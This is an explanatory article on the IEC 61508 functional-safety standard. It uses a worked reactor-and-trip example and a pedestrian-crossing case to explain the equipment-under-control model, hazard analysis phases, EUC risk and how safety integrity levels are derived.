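# The equipment-under-control model in IEC 61508 and where it places hazards

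## What are the equipment under control and the safety-related system?

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable systems used to keep dangerous equipment safe, such as the computer that shuts down part of a chemical plant when the pressure gets too high. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a Geneva body in which national committees agree on standards for electrical technology, publishes it in seven parts. Parts 1 to 3 contain the requirements, Part 4 the definitions, and Parts 5 to 7 guidance and example methods. IEC intends this generic standard to be used directly in industries that have no standard of their own, and otherwise as a basis for committees to write narrower standards, such as IEC 61511 for process plants, IEC 62061 for machinery and ISO 26262 for cars.

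IEC 61508 is based on a distinction between the equipment under control (EUC) and the safety-related systems. The EUC does something useful but poses a risk in doing it. People add safety-related systems to reduce that risk to a level society will accept. The lecture slides in the University of Edinburgh's *Safety Systems* (2024) include a diagram, credited to Felix Redmill, with a box each for the equipment, its control system and a protection system. The diagram is labelled "Utility + risks" because the equipment produces both.

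### Origins and editions

The safety consultant Fowler (2022), in *IEC 61508 Viewpoint on System Safety in the Transport Sector*, traces the standard's roots to the process industries, meaning refineries, chemical works and other plants that turn materials into products by reaction, heat and pressure. Its vocabulary still fits a chemical works better than a railway, although Fowler says the intention was always for other industries to adapt it. He calls it probably the most widely accepted generic standard on functional safety.

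IEC published the first edition of IEC 61508 in stages between 1998 and 2000 and replaced it with a second in April 2010. The catalogue entry for Part 1 (IEC, 2010) gives a "stability date" of 2026, meaning that the responsible committee undertook to leave the text unchanged until then.

The 61508 Association, a cross-industry group that supports users of the standard, expects the third edition in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). National committees had from 14 February to 9 May 2025 to vote on a draft of the new Part 4, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), which adds definitions for artificial intelligence as a class of software technology. IEC registered the final text of Part 2 on 29 May 2026. IEC (2026) lists Part 1 as still in development, with voting due to close on 13 November 2026, and IEC gives the same date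 for Part 4. Until the new edition is published, the 2010 text stands, so its definitions apply here.

### A reactor, its controller and its trip

When a chemical reaction runs under pressure in a steel vessel, the vessel and its piping are the equipment under control. Gas enters through a feed line, the reaction consumes it, and the product drains away. The pressure stays near 10 bar as long as gas arrives no faster than the reaction consumes it.

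A controller reads a pressure sensor and adjusts a control valve in the feed line to hold the pressure at 10 bar. The sensor, controller and control valve make up the EUC control system.

The same line has a feed valve farther up that the controller cannot move. This valve belongs to a trip, a device with its own pressure sensor and logic. The trip normally leaves the valve open. If the pressure reaches 15 bar, the trip shuts the valve and stops the flow of gas, well before the pressure reaches the 20 bar the vessel is designed for. The trip, including its sensor and valve, is the safety-related system. The pressures are invented, but the layout is common in process plants.

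### Harm, hazard and risk

Part 4 of the second edition of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010) defines the terms for the whole series. Many of the basic definitions come from ISO/IEC Guide 51, an older guide for people who write safety standards.

Harm is injury, damage to health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a "potential source of harm", and in the reactor the hazard is the gas under pressure. IEC notes that the term covers both immediate dangers, such as fire and explosion, and dangers that can damage a person's health over years, such as a toxic release.

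A hazardous event is an "event that may result in harm". For the reactor, that event is the vessel bursting. The word "may" matters because IEC makes the outcome depend on who or what is exposed and, for people, on whether they can escape afterwards. A burst at night in an empty building injures nobody but still wrecks the building, which is harm under the definition.

Risk is the "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm and the severity of that harm". Engineers can therefore use the same scale to compare a burst that happens once in ten thousand years beside a crowded canteen with a minor leak that happens every spring. Tolerable risk is the risk that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". Engineers have to take it from law, custom or company policy because they can't determine it by measuring the vessel. It can change without any change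 to the vessel.

IEC then defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", so a safe reactor might still burst, but only at a rate people have agreed to accept. A safe state is the state of the equipment when safety in this sense is achieved. The reactor is in a safe state when the feed valve is shut and the pressure is falling. IEC allows that equipment may have to pass through several intermediate safe states before reaching the final one, and that in some situations a safe state lasts only while the equipment is being controlled. For example, switching off an aircraft in flight would not make it safe.

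### The equipment and its control system

The IEC defines the equipment under control very broadly, as "equipment, machinery, apparatus or plant used for manufacturing, process, transportation, medical or other activities". This definition lists purposes but does not mention danger. Fowler adds that the essential property of the equipment, whatever its form, is that it is inherently hazardous. Without that property, there would be no risk to reduce and the rest of the standard would have no purpose.

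Fowler also stretches the term. He suggests that the flow of traffic along a road, the movement of trains along a track or the flow of aircraft through a block of airspace might each count as an EUC, because the definition does not prohibit it. In his example of pedestrians who have to cross a busy road, he makes the traffic the EUC and puts the pedestrians in its environment, because the traffic endangers the pedestrians and not the other way round. The definition's list of activities is open-ended enough to allow this, but its list of nouns is less so, and a flow of aircraft is not obviously a piece of equipment or a plant. The road example does show that somebody has to choose what the equipment is before any analysis can start. That choice is obvious for the reactor, but Fowler warns that it is not always so.

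The EUC control system takes signals from the process, an operator or both, and produces outputs "causing the EUC to operate in the desired manner". The desired manner is what the owner wants from the equipment, which for the reactor is steady production at 10 bar. IEC counts the sensors and valves (the "input devices and final elements") as part of the control system. People can be part of it too, and on Fowler's road it consists largely of drivers, with their habit of obeying signals and their wish not to hit anyone.

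A one-sentence note in the 2010 definition of the EUC states that the control system is "separate and distinct from the EUC", but Fowler writes that it "could be an integral part of the EUC or a separate system". The two statements are easier to reconcile if the note is about the analysis. Whoever describes the plant would then list the control system separately, even where it shares a cabinet with the EUC. If the note were about hardware, it would conflict with Fowler's statement and be false of a modern industrial robot, whose controller, motors and arm are designed as one product. IEC does not explain the note, so reading it as being about the analysis is an interpretation.

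This boundary matters less than one might expect. IEC uses "EUC risk" to mean the risk from the equipment or from its interaction with the control system, before protection is taken into account. Runaway pressure therefore counts towards EUC risk whether it is caused by a faulty controller or by a sudden change in the reaction. According to the University of Edinburgh slides, software can cause harm only through the EUC. For example, a wrong number in the reactor's controller does no harm until it causes a valve to open.

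### The safety-related system and what it does

A safety-related system has to meet two conditions. It carries out the safety functions needed to bring the equipment to a safe state or keep it there, and its designers intend it to achieve, alone or with other measures, the reliability those functions require. The standard grades that reliability in four safety integrity levels. IEC also calls it a "designated" system, because equipment that contributes to safety is not safety-related until someone designates it as such and claims a share of the risk reduction for it. The reactor's controller, for example, keeps the pressure down throughout the working day, and in that sense it does more for safety than the trip, which may act once in several years. Without that designation and claim, the controller still counts as a source of the risk that the trip is there to reduce.

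A safety-related system covers the whole chain from measurement to action. IEC's definition of an electronic system includes power supplies, sensors, communication paths and actuators, so a trip fails if its valve jams, even if its logic works perfectly. A person can also be part of the chain, for example an operator who closes a valve by hand when an alarm sounds, although Fowler quotes a note in Part 1 that the standard does not treat the human side of the design in detail. A safety-related system may prevent the hazardous event, as the trip does, or reduce its consequences, as would a gas detector that starts the emergency ventilation after a leak.

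In the definition Fowler reproduces, a safety function is carried out by a safety-related system to bring the equipment to a safe state, or keep it there, with regard to one specific hazardous event. For the reactor, the function is to shut the feed valve at 15 bar so that the vessel does not burst. If the reaction could also overheat and give off a toxic vapour, that would be a different hazardous event and would need its own function, perhaps flooding the cooling jacket. The same electronic unit could carry out both functions.

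IEC groups forms of protection that are not electronic as "other risk reduction measures". On the reactor, these might include a blast wall around the vessel or a spring-loaded relief valve, which opens under pressure without an electrical signal. Fowler sorts the options for his road in the same way. He classes a signal-controlled crossing as a safety-related system, and its supporting road markings and warning signs as other risk reduction measures, along with a footbridge, an underpass or a bypass that takes away the through traffic. Other risk reduction measures count towards the total reduction in risk, but the standard leaves their design to other rules. Fowler thinks they deserve the same rigour.

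Functional safety, the phrase in the standard's title, is the part of overall safety that depends on these systems and measures working correctly. It covers the equipment and its control system, not everything that can go wrong on the site. Fowler contrasts it with "health and safety at work". For example, if a technician slips on a wet floor beside the reactor, the accident doesn't involve the failure of a trip or relief valve.

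### Why keep protection apart from control?

In a note to the definition of a safety-related system, IEC allows engineers to put the safety functions in the EUC control system, in independent systems dedicated to safety, or in both. The reactor's owner could in principle save money by programming the existing controller to close the valve when the pressure reaches 15 bar, instead of installing a separate trip, but engineers have good reasons to be wary of this.

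The strongest is that the controller is one of the things most likely to cause the high pressure. Suppose the pressure runs away once in ten years, and the trip fails to act on one such occasion in a hundred. If the two failures are independent, the vessel goes unprotected about once in a thousand years. Now suppose the controller and trip share a single pressure sensor, and one runaway in five happens because this sensor sticks at 10 bar. The controller keeps feeding gas, and the trip receives the same false reading and leaves its valve open. Those cases alone leave the vessel unprotected once in fifty years, about twenty times as often as before, even though the trip is just as well built and still stops most runaways.

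The aims of control and protection can also conflict. IEC divides safety-related systems broadly into control systems and protection systems. Fowler explains that a safety-related control system keeps the equipment safe while it goes on running, whereas a protection system puts it into a safer state even if that interrupts production. The reactor's trip is a protection system, and the owner loses output every time it acts. Staff who want to keep the plant running therefore have a constant motive to adjust the trip, and this is easier when its setting is one of hundreds of parameters in a controller they retune every week.

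Separate protection is also easier to verify. A trip that compares one pressure with one limit is simple enough for an engineer to examine completely, and it can stay unchanged for years. A process controller has many loops, displays and network links, and its owners change it often. If the protection is part of the controller, somebody has to show that no fault or change elsewhere in the controller can interfere with it, and has to show this again after each change.

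Such separation is a matter of degree. The reactor's two valves sit in the same feed line, and a residue that clogs one pressure sensor may clog the other. If a technician calibrates both sensors with the same faulty gauge, both will have the same error, and the two systems will no longer be independent even if the drawings show them as separate.

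## Where does the standard look for hazards?

Before engineers can specify the reactor's trip, someone has to work out how the reactor could harm people without one. IEC 61508 builds this order into its overall safety lifecycle, a sequence of phases from the first idea for a plant to its decommissioning. In *Functional Safety*, her lecture notes for the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Lundteigen (2026) counts sixteen phases. Engineers look for hazards in the first three, write down what protection has to achieve in phase 4, divide that work among protective systems in phase 5, and build those systems in phase 10. So when they look for hazards, they have only the equipment and its control system to examine.

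The requirements for phases 1 to 3 are in clauses 7.2 to 7.4 of Part 1. All three phases were already in the final draft of the first edition, from December 1997. The 2010 edition kept them but lengthened the list of circumstances the search has to cover.

### Concept, scope and analysis

In the 1997 draft, IEC asks the team to become thoroughly familiar with the EUC, the control functions it needs and its physical surroundings during phase 1, the concept phase. The team collects the safety regulations in force and facts about the likely hazards, such as whether a substance is toxic, flammable or corrosive. It also considers how other equipment nearby might interact with the EUC. At the reactor, the team might learn that the gas burns easily and that a fire in a neighbouring storage tank would heat the vessel. Fowler regards this phase as preparation for the safety assessment, not part of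 it. The draft separates the two less clearly, since it already requires the team to determine the likely sources of hazards in this phase.

In phase 2 the team sets the scope of the analysis. It specifies which physical equipment to include, which external events to consider and which subsystems are connected with the hazards. It also decides which kinds of initiating event to cover, such as component failures, faulty procedures, human error, or a single cause that disables several things at once. Fowler points out that the boundaries of the analysis need not match the physical limits of the plant. The reactor's owner could leave out the loading dock, even though it is on the same site and has dangers of its own.

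Phase 3 is the hazard and risk analysis. The team determines the hazards and hazardous events, then the sequences of events that lead to them, and then the EUC risk for each hazardous event. In one such sequence, the pressure sensor sticks at 10 bar and the controller keeps feeding gas until the reactor vessel bursts. The team then judges how often this would happen and whom it would hurt, either in numbers or in rough categories.

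IEC 61508 limits the preliminary analysis to the equipment under control (EUC), the EUC control system and human factors, so the trip is not part of it. The reason, according to a note, is that engineers can base the requirements for protection on risk only if they have considered the equipment and its control system. Fowler calls it vital to understand this and complains that important parts of the transport sector do not. In his view, they put far more effort into the reliability of their safety systems than into asking how much those systems reduce risk.

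Looking at the equipment first also has a practical advantage, because the team can still change it. IEC requires the team to consider eliminating each hazard and calls elimination at source "of primary importance", even though the standard doesn't cover the methods for doing it. If the reactor's owner could take gas from a supply that never exceeds 18 bar, the feed alone could not burst a vessel designed for 20 bar, and the team might not need a trip for that event.

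The first analysis is seldom the last, because IEC requires a further analysis if a later decision changes the basis of an earlier decision. Its example is a safety-related valve. The first analysis considers what happens if the valve fails open or closed. When engineers later examine the detailed design of the control system, they discover that the valve can also oscillate, which creates a new route to a hazardous event. In these later analyses, a team can also identify hazards that the protective system itself introduces.

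### Which circumstances must the team consider?

*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* quotes the 2010 wording of IEC's central requirement in full. The team has to determine the hazards of the EUC and its control system under "all reasonably foreseeable circumstances". These include fault conditions, reasonably foreseeable misuse, and malevolent or unauthorised action, and IEC asks for particular attention to abnormal or infrequent modes of operation. The analysis also covers normal operation, which this list omits. The stated objective includes "all modes of operation", and Fowler summarises the circumstances as principally normal, abnormal and failure conditions.

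The following cases at the reactor, all invented, would fall under the requirement:

| Circumstance | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|
| Normal operation | The vessel holds gas at 10 bar while people work beside it. |
| Abnormal or infrequent operation | During start-up, gas enters before the reaction has begun to consume it. |
| Fault | The pressure sensor sticks, and the controller keeps feeding gas. |
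| Reasonably foreseeable misuse | Operators set the controller above the approved pressure to raise output. |
| Malevolent or unauthorised action | An intruder gets into the controller over the network and opens the control valve. |

IEC added malevolent action most recently, in the 2010 edition. The 1997 draft mentions only faults and misuse. IEC's marked-up copy of the 2010 edition, which shows the changes from the first, has a new entry requiring teams to consider malevolent and unauthorised actions in every relevant phase of the lifecycle. This would cover a contractor who tampers with the controller during maintenance as well as an outside hacker. If the team finds such a threat reasonably foreseeable, IEC says the team "should" analyse it further, which in a standard is a recommendation and not a requirement. For details, IEC refers readers to a separate series, IEC 62443.

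*Cybersecurity in IEC 61508:2010 and IEC 61511:2016* also uses a reactor to show what an intruder could do. The intruder could create a dangerous temperature by letting in more reactants. The intruder could also make a known hazard more frequent. If overheating that the analysts expected once a year happened every day, their analysis would no longer hold. Or the intruder could block the safety function, for example by cutting off its sensor readings. The first two attacks affect the equipment's own hazards, while the third affects only the protection. The chapter criticises the standard for calling for security analyses but no particular defence. This is a fair description of the 2010 text, which specifies where analysts should look but leaves the remedy to other documents.

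### A hazard need not be a malfunction

In 2010 IEC rewrote the standard's statement of scope to cover achieving a tolerable risk by means of safety-related systems. This replaced the first edition's reference to "possible hazards caused by failures of the safety functions", which had encouraged readers to see functional safety as a matter of preventing malfunctions. People often describe it that way. Bell, a former chair of IEC's working group on functional safety, begins an encyclopaedia article on the draft standard by writing that machinery and plant can present risks "if they malfunction".

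A hazard can exist without a malfunction, so the malfunction reading is too simple as an account of what a hazard is. Gas at 10 bar is a potential source of harm even when every part of the reactor works perfectly. Lundteigen gives the example of a washing machine. The hazards are the rotating drum and the water, and the hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the machine is running. The drum rotates because the machine is working. If the motor failed, the drum would no longer be able to crush fingers.

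The idea that the standard looks for malfunctions is more accurate for hazardous events. Lundteigen describes a hazardous event as a significant deviation from regular operation that may develop into an accident if nobody acts. A bursting vessel is one example, and a team tracing how it might burst will spend much of its time on stuck sensors and jammed valves.

Even so, harm can occur without a deviation. A plant whose design let a little toxic vapour escape with every batch could injure its workers over the years while running exactly to specification. Traffic can endanger a pedestrian even when every driver is sober, attentive and within the speed limit. A team that listed only malfunctions would overlook both cases, which the standard does not permit.

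### The risk of a plant nobody runs

The last output of phase 3 is the EUC risk, which for the reactor is the risk of a hypothetical plant without the trip, the relief valve or the blast wall, but with the controller still running. If the pressure runs away once in ten years and every unchecked runaway bursts the vessel, the EUC risk is one burst in ten years, together with the harm each burst does to people and property.

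Fowler represents the unprotected equipment in a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back through the combinations of events that could cause it. He gives the safety function a failure probability of 1, so the risk at the top of the tree is the EUC risk. Because the safety function never acts in this model, nothing else about it affects the EUC risk, including the chance that it acts wrongly and causes harm.

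IEC uses the risk of the unprotected equipment as a reference point. Bell pictures a scale with this risk at one end and the target risk at the other, and protection has to make up the difference. Without the reference point, the reasoning would be circular. A reactor with a good trip hardly ever bursts, so a team that started from the protected plant could conclude that the risk was already low and the reactor needed no trip.

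EUC risk is hard to estimate because people rarely get to observe equipment without its protection. If a reactor's trip acts about once in ten years, the team can estimate from the log how often the vessel would have been in danger, after discarding any occasions when the trip acted for no reason. Fowler says that estimating EUC risk can be quite difficult for any application, and especially in transport. A likely reason is that the protection on a road, on a railway or in a block of airspace is as old as the activity and works all the time, so it leaves no log of separate occasions. Signallers, for example, have always kept trains apart, and nobody can run the trains without them to measure the risk. Accident statistics are no substitute, because they record only the harm that the protection failed to prevent.

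Fowler's comments on self-driving cars show how easily people confuse the two. In April 2021 Grant Shapps, then the UK's Transport Secretary, wrote on Twitter that 85% of road accidents involve some human error and that self-driving cars would make journeys safer. British police forces and other bodies had reported 1,752 road deaths for the year to June 2019, and Fowler puts the number due at least partly to human error at about 1,450. He argues that these figures don't show that more reliable automated drivers would save most of those lives, because they leave out the countless millions of occasions on which human drivers prevented a fatal accident. An automated car must do at least as well on those occasions, or deaths could rise enormously.

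The objection is sound, but Fowler also calls the accidents that drivers prevent "the EUC Risk", which doesn't fit the definition. EUC risk is the risk without the protective measures but with the control system still in place. Fowler counts drivers as part of that control system, so their skill has already lowered the EUC risk. To include the accidents they prevent, he would have to classify them as protection instead. The size of the EUC risk therefore depends on whether drivers are classified as control or protection, and either is defensible for a person who both steers the car and avoids the pedestrian.

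IEC 61508 also allows teams to set a tolerable rate for the hazardous event itself. Fowler explains that to do this, they need to know the event's consequences but not how often it would happen without protection.

### Fowler's pedestrian crossing

Fowler applies the same phases to his busy road, treating the traffic as the EUC and the drivers as most of its control system. In the concept phase, the team finds out what kinds of vehicle use the road and how many pass at different times of the day and week. The environment includes the pedestrians, the width of the road, the weather, the speed limit, any nearby school and possible roadworks. The team needs to know the pedestrians' ages and disabilities, and to allow for people taking risks even though they want to avoid being hit.

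Fowler suggests limiting the analysis to a designated crossing area and to hazards that the traffic causes. He would leave out collisions between vehicles, and also vehicles that run into areas reserved for pedestrians.

His main hazard is that drivers and pedestrians intend to occupy the same area of road at the same time. This can happen without anyone making a mistake, because some people want to cross a road that others want to drive along. He adds two more hazards that it "might also be relevant to consider": a driver failing to avoid a stray pedestrian (a failure of the control system) and a pedestrian failing to notice an oncoming vehicle (a failure in the environment). These two look more like steps in a sequence of events than sources of harm, since a pedestrian who fails to look is in danger only when a vehicle is heading for the same spot.

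Fowler derives a requirement from the main hazard, which exists only when pedestrians and moving traffic are in the same place at the same time. Removing either condition removes the hazard, so the safety function has to keep pedestrians safely apart from moving traffic "temporally and/or spatially" in the area of potential conflict. Traffic signals would separate them in time, and a footbridge or underpass would separate them in space. The requirement mentions none of these, so engineers can decide what protection must do before they choose a technology. It also doesn't depend on any failure, since Fowler derives it from ordinary traffic and ordinary pedestrians.

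### Would a different boundary change the result?

Fowler partly tests this, apparently without meaning to. In phase 4 he describes the EUC control system as the actions pedestrians and vehicles take to avoid each other, which moves the pedestrians' behaviour out of the environment. The main hazard stays the same because its wording covers both the traffic and the pedestrians, and the requirement also stays the same. An inattentive pedestrian, however, now counts as a failure of the control system. This matters in practice because IEC 61508 limits how reliable a team may assume an ordinary control system to be, and that limit would apply to the pedestrians' alertness.

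The team could also reverse Fowler's choice, making the flow of pedestrians the EUC and the traffic its environment. Vehicles and pedestrians would still be heading for the same piece of road, and the team would still have to separate them in time or space. But the search for further hazards would change, because IEC 61508 requires the team to look for faults, misuse and malevolent action in the EUC and its control system. If the traffic is the EUC, that includes a lorry whose brakes fail and a driver who deliberately aims at a crowd, but if the pedestrians are the EUC, both are external events that the team has to remember to include when it sets the scope. Fowler's choice of the traffic is therefore a good one, although his main result does not depend on it.

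Changing the scope makes more difference, and any of three changes could decide the choice between signals and a bridge. If the team includes collisions between vehicles, it has to consider cars running into the back of a queue at a red light, which a footbridge would not cause. If it includes hazards that the traffic does not cause, people falling on the footbridge steps count against the bridge. If it looks beyond the designated crossing area, it may find that people run across the road fifty metres away because climbing the bridge takes too long. In that case, the bridge would meet Fowler's requirement completely inside the crossing area while pedestrians were still being killed just outside it.

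Lundteigen offers rules of thumb for the same problem. She advises against cutting the EUC into pieces so small that the analysis misses how they interact. A ship's propeller alone is too small because it works together with the engines. A whole ship is too large because the risks in the hull differ from those on the deck, so the team should split it into several EUCs. The choice also depends on the kind of hazard. She suggests tanks, compressors and pipelines for leaks of dangerous fluids, and a whole room for fire, so that the analysis covers all the sources of fire together. A team following this advice needs some idea of the hazards when it draws the boundary, although IEC places the boundary in phase 2 and the search for hazards in phase 3. IEC allows for this, and Fowler quotes its note that a team may have to go back and forth between the two phases several times.

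## How much protection is required, and when does the control system count as protection?

The team estimates the EUC risk in phase 3. In phase 4 it compares that estimate with the tolerable risk and specifies what the protection has to do and how dependably. In phase 5 it assigns these requirements to particular measures, such as a trip and a relief valve.

### From EUC risk to a failure target

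Fowler identifies three steps in phase 4. The team first names an overall safety function for each hazardous event. It then describes what the function must do, without specifying the technology. For the reactor, this could be to keep the vessel pressure below 20 bar. Finally, the team sets a safety integrity requirement. Safety integrity is the probability that a safety-related system performs its safety functions satisfactorily under all the stated conditions and within a stated time.

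The team can express this requirement as the highest tolerable rate of the hazardous event, or as the necessary risk reduction, which is the amount by which protection must lower the EUC risk so that it does not exceed the tolerable risk.

Suppose the reactor's pressure runs away 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years on average, and every runaway without protection bursts the vessel and injures someone. Suppose also that society tolerates 2 × 10⁻⁴ such accidents a year, or one in 5,000 years. If the trip is the only protection and fails on a fraction *p* of runaways, accidents happen 0.1 × *p* times a year. The team therefore needs:

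0.1 × *p* ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴, which gives *p* ≤ 2 × 10⁻³

The trip may fail on at most one runaway in 500, so the necessary risk reduction is a factor of 500. A trip that failed on one runaway in 100 would leave the risk five times too high.

IEC calls a limit like this 2 × 10⁻³ a target failure measure. It covers only dangerous failures, which stop a safety function from working when needed or make it less likely to work. If the trip's valve jams open, the trip has failed dangerously. If the valve closes because the power fails, the owner loses production, but the vessel stays protected.

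In phase 5 the team may share the factor of 500 among several measures. If a spring-loaded relief valve prevents nine bursts in ten, it supplies a factor of 10. The trip then has to supply only a factor of 50, so it may fail on one runaway in 50. This works only if the trip and the relief valve fail independently.

Fowler finds IEC's guidance on this step "less than helpful". IEC tells teams to use appropriate techniques for combining probabilities, but in phase 5 nobody has chosen the technology yet, so teams have little basis for deciding each system's share. He treats any figures from this phase as tentative until the designers confirm them in phase 10.

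### Four levels on two scales

IEC groups target failure measures into four safety integrity levels (SILs). The levels have two scales, and how often the safety function has to act determines which one applies:

| SIL | Low-demand mode: average probability of a dangerous failure on demand | High-demand or continuous mode: average frequency of dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
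| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit but not its upper one.

A demand is an occasion on which the safety function has to act. A function works in low-demand mode if demands come no more than once a year, and in high-demand mode if they come more often. In continuous mode, the function keeps the equipment safe as part of normal operation, so there are no separate demands to count. The reactor's trip faces a demand once in ten years, so it works in low-demand mode, where its target of 2 × 10⁻³ falls in SIL 2. *IEC61508-Compliant Safety System*, from the control-equipment maker Yokogawa, puts process-plant safety systems in general in low-demand mode.

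IEC 61508 needs two scales because a dangerous failure of a trip is usually hidden. The valve could jam, and nobody would know until a technician tested it or the pressure rose. Suppose the trip fails dangerously 4 × 10⁻⁷ times an hour, or about once in 285 years, and technicians test it once a year. On average, a failure goes unnoticed for half a year, so the trip is out of order for about 1.75 × 10⁻³ of the time. That is also the chance that it is out of order when the pressure rises out of control, and it is just within the target.

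If the pressure ran away every day, the annual test would hardly help, because the first runaway after the trip failed would burst the vessel, probably within a day. The vessel would burst about as often as the trip failed, once in 285 years, but the tolerable rate is once in 5,000 years. To meet that rate, the trip could fail no more than about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ times an hour, which falls in SIL 3. When demands are frequent, the accident rate depends on how often the function fails and hardly at all on the number of demands.

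The safety consultant Redmill (2000) explains in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* that the limits in the two columns differ by a factor of about 10⁴ because a year has roughly 10⁴ hours. With one demand a year, a function that fails on one demand in a thousand allows one accident in a thousand years, or about 10⁻⁷ an hour. Both figures are on the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3. The value 10⁻⁵ is therefore the strictest in the first column but the laxest in the second.

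The scales stop at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ an hour because IEC sets these as the lowest targets for a single electronic safety-related system. In 2010 it considered them the best that relatively complex systems could achieve, but accepted that simpler designs might do better. If the reactor needed its risk cut by a factor of a million, the team could not assign the whole reduction to one trip, however well built, and would have to add other protection or change the plant.

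IEC 61508 does not prescribe a SIL for any safety function, or a method for finding one. The reactor calculation is one possible method. Part 5 also has qualitative methods, in which the team rates factors such as the severity of harm in broad categories and reads off a SIL without calculating a risk.

### What a SIL leaves out

Each SIL covers a tenfold range, so specifying the level alone is not enough. A trip that failed on eight runaways in a thousand would be within SIL 2, but the reactor would have 8 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, four times the tolerable rate. The team has to give the designers the target probability of failure on demand, 2 × 10⁻³, as well as the level.

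The trip may also work perfectly and still not prevent the burst. Fowler treats this separately from breakdowns and from spurious operation, in which protection acts when it isn't needed. If the pressure climbed from 15 to 20 bar before the valve could close in one runaway in a thousand, these cases alone would cause 10⁻⁴ accidents a year, half of what society tolerates. The trip could then break down in only about one runaway in a thousand. If the valve were too slow in three runaways in a thousand, the risk would be too high even if the trip never broke down. A stricter SIL would not help, and the team would need a faster valve or a lower trip setting. Fowler therefore wants teams to work out how far a failure-free safety function would reduce the risk before they ask how often it may fail.

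Redmill objects to people using SILs for things they do not describe, as in "a SIL 3 pump". A pump has no SIL of its own, because which of its failures are dangerous depends on what it is used for. Stopping is dangerous if the pump supplies cooling water, but may be the safest thing it can do if it feeds the reactor with gas. A note in the 2010 definition supports this view, stating that a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element, or component" and that "SIL 2 safety-related system" means only that the system could support safety functions up to SIL 2.

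People still describe single components as having a SIL. The engineer John O'Sullivan, writing for Engineers Ireland, gives "This PLC CPU is rated SIL3" as an example of convenient shorthand (a PLC is an industrial control computer), though he adds that the level is only part of a larger approach to functional safety. The shorthand is harmless between people who know that it means "suitable for use in a SIL 3 function", but it can mislead a buyer into thinking that installing such a computer makes the trip SIL 3. The trip also needs a sensor and a valve, and either could fail far more often than the computer.

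Redmill also warns against confusing dangerous failures with failures in general. A designer who applies the SIL 2 limit to every failure of the trip, including those that only stop production, will design for more reliability than the safety requirement specifies.

His most serious objection concerns software. Engineers can estimate from past use how fast hardware wears out, but software doesn't wear out. All its faults are systematic, meaning that someone introduced them by making a mistake in the specification, design or code. Testing complex software for long enough to show that it fails as rarely as the higher levels require is impractical. Standards therefore also use the SIL to decide how rigorous the development process has to be, with higher levels requiring more demanding methods of design, checking and documentation.

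Redmill cites a warning by Hamilton and Rees about a false argument this encourages, that developers have produced a SIL 2 system because the customer required one and they followed the SIL 2 process. In his view, a good process raises confidence but does not prove any failure rate, and the choice of methods for each level rests on value judgements.

IEC concedes much of this in the introduction to Part 1, which says that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified and that the requirements on them come from experience and judgement. The standard still allows developers to claim that they have achieved the target failure measure if they have met all its requirements. This is close to the argument Hamilton and Rees reject, although the requirements include testing and independent assessment as well as following a process. So the figure of 2 × 10⁻³ for the reactor's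 trip is an estimate for the valve and sensor, but largely a convention for any software between them.

UK law requires owners to reduce risk to as low as reasonably practicable, which may be well below the tolerable level. Redmill points out that nobody can judge what is reasonably practicable until designers have compared options and costs, yet the team sets the SIL earlier, from the tolerable risk. If a cheap second valve would cut the reactor's accident rate by another factor of ten, the owner might have to fit it even though the SIL 2 trip already brings the risk down to the tolerable level.

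Redmill concludes that the SIL is useful but not indispensable, because the analysis needed to derive it already gives designers what they need. The reactor's designers could work from a 2 × 10⁻³ probability of dangerous failure on demand without referring to SIL 2.

### When does the controller count as protection?

The trip's target depends on how often the pressure runs away, which depends largely on the controller. A team could therefore relax this target on paper by claiming that the controller is very reliable. If the pressure ran away once in a hundred years instead of once in ten, the trip would be allowed to fail on one runaway in 50, and SIL 1 would be enough.

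Clause 7.5.2.5 of Part 1 limits such claims. As Fowler quotes it, a team that claims fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour for a single function of the EUC control system has to treat the control system as safety-related. This threshold, about one dangerous failure in eleven years, is also the upper limit of SIL 1 on the hourly scale. Any lower rate therefore falls within one of the four levels, and the control system has to meet the requirements for that level.

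The reactor's assumed runaway rate of once in ten years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ an hour. Even if the controller causes every runaway, the team is just on the permitted side of the limit and can leave the controller as ordinary equipment. If the team claims one runaway in a hundred years, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, the controller has to meet the requirements for SIL 1. The owner can choose between an ordinary controller with a SIL 2 trip and a SIL 1 controller with a SIL 1 trip. The second choice is often unattractive because the owner would have to manage every change to the controller under the standard.

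The rule applies to the performance the team claims for the controller, whatever its actual performance. A controller that runs for fifty years without a dangerous failure can remain ordinary equipment as long as nobody takes credit for that record in the risk calculation. The limit is therefore conservative, since the real EUC risk may be lower than the team is allowed to assume and the trip may be stricter than it needs to be.

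Clause 7.5.2.6 covers a control system whose failures place demands on protection but which the team does not intend to designate as safety-related. Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...*, a support page from the automation company, summarises the conditions under an older clause number. The team has to:

- assume a dangerous failure rate above 10⁻⁵ an hour;
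- demonstrate adequately that the control system achieves the rate assumed;
- identify all its reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes;
- keep it separate from the protection.

Even a modest claim can be difficult to demonstrate. Redmill notes that classifying a trip as low-demand implies that the equipment and its controller fail dangerously no more than once a year, or about 10⁻⁴ times an hour. He places that rate at "the very limit of practical testability", except where many copies of the equipment are in use. The reactor's owner assumes a tenth of that rate. Testing one new controller for a few months would not support this assumption, but ten years of records from fifty similar reactors would, since they should contain about fifty runaways.

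Such records are evidence only for similar conditions. In Fowler's example of a busy road, the control system is people's habit of avoiding each other. On a quiet road, that habit may make the risk tolerable without further protection, but it becomes much less effective as pedestrian and vehicle traffic increases. A low accident rate in a village would therefore not justify the same claim for a city street.

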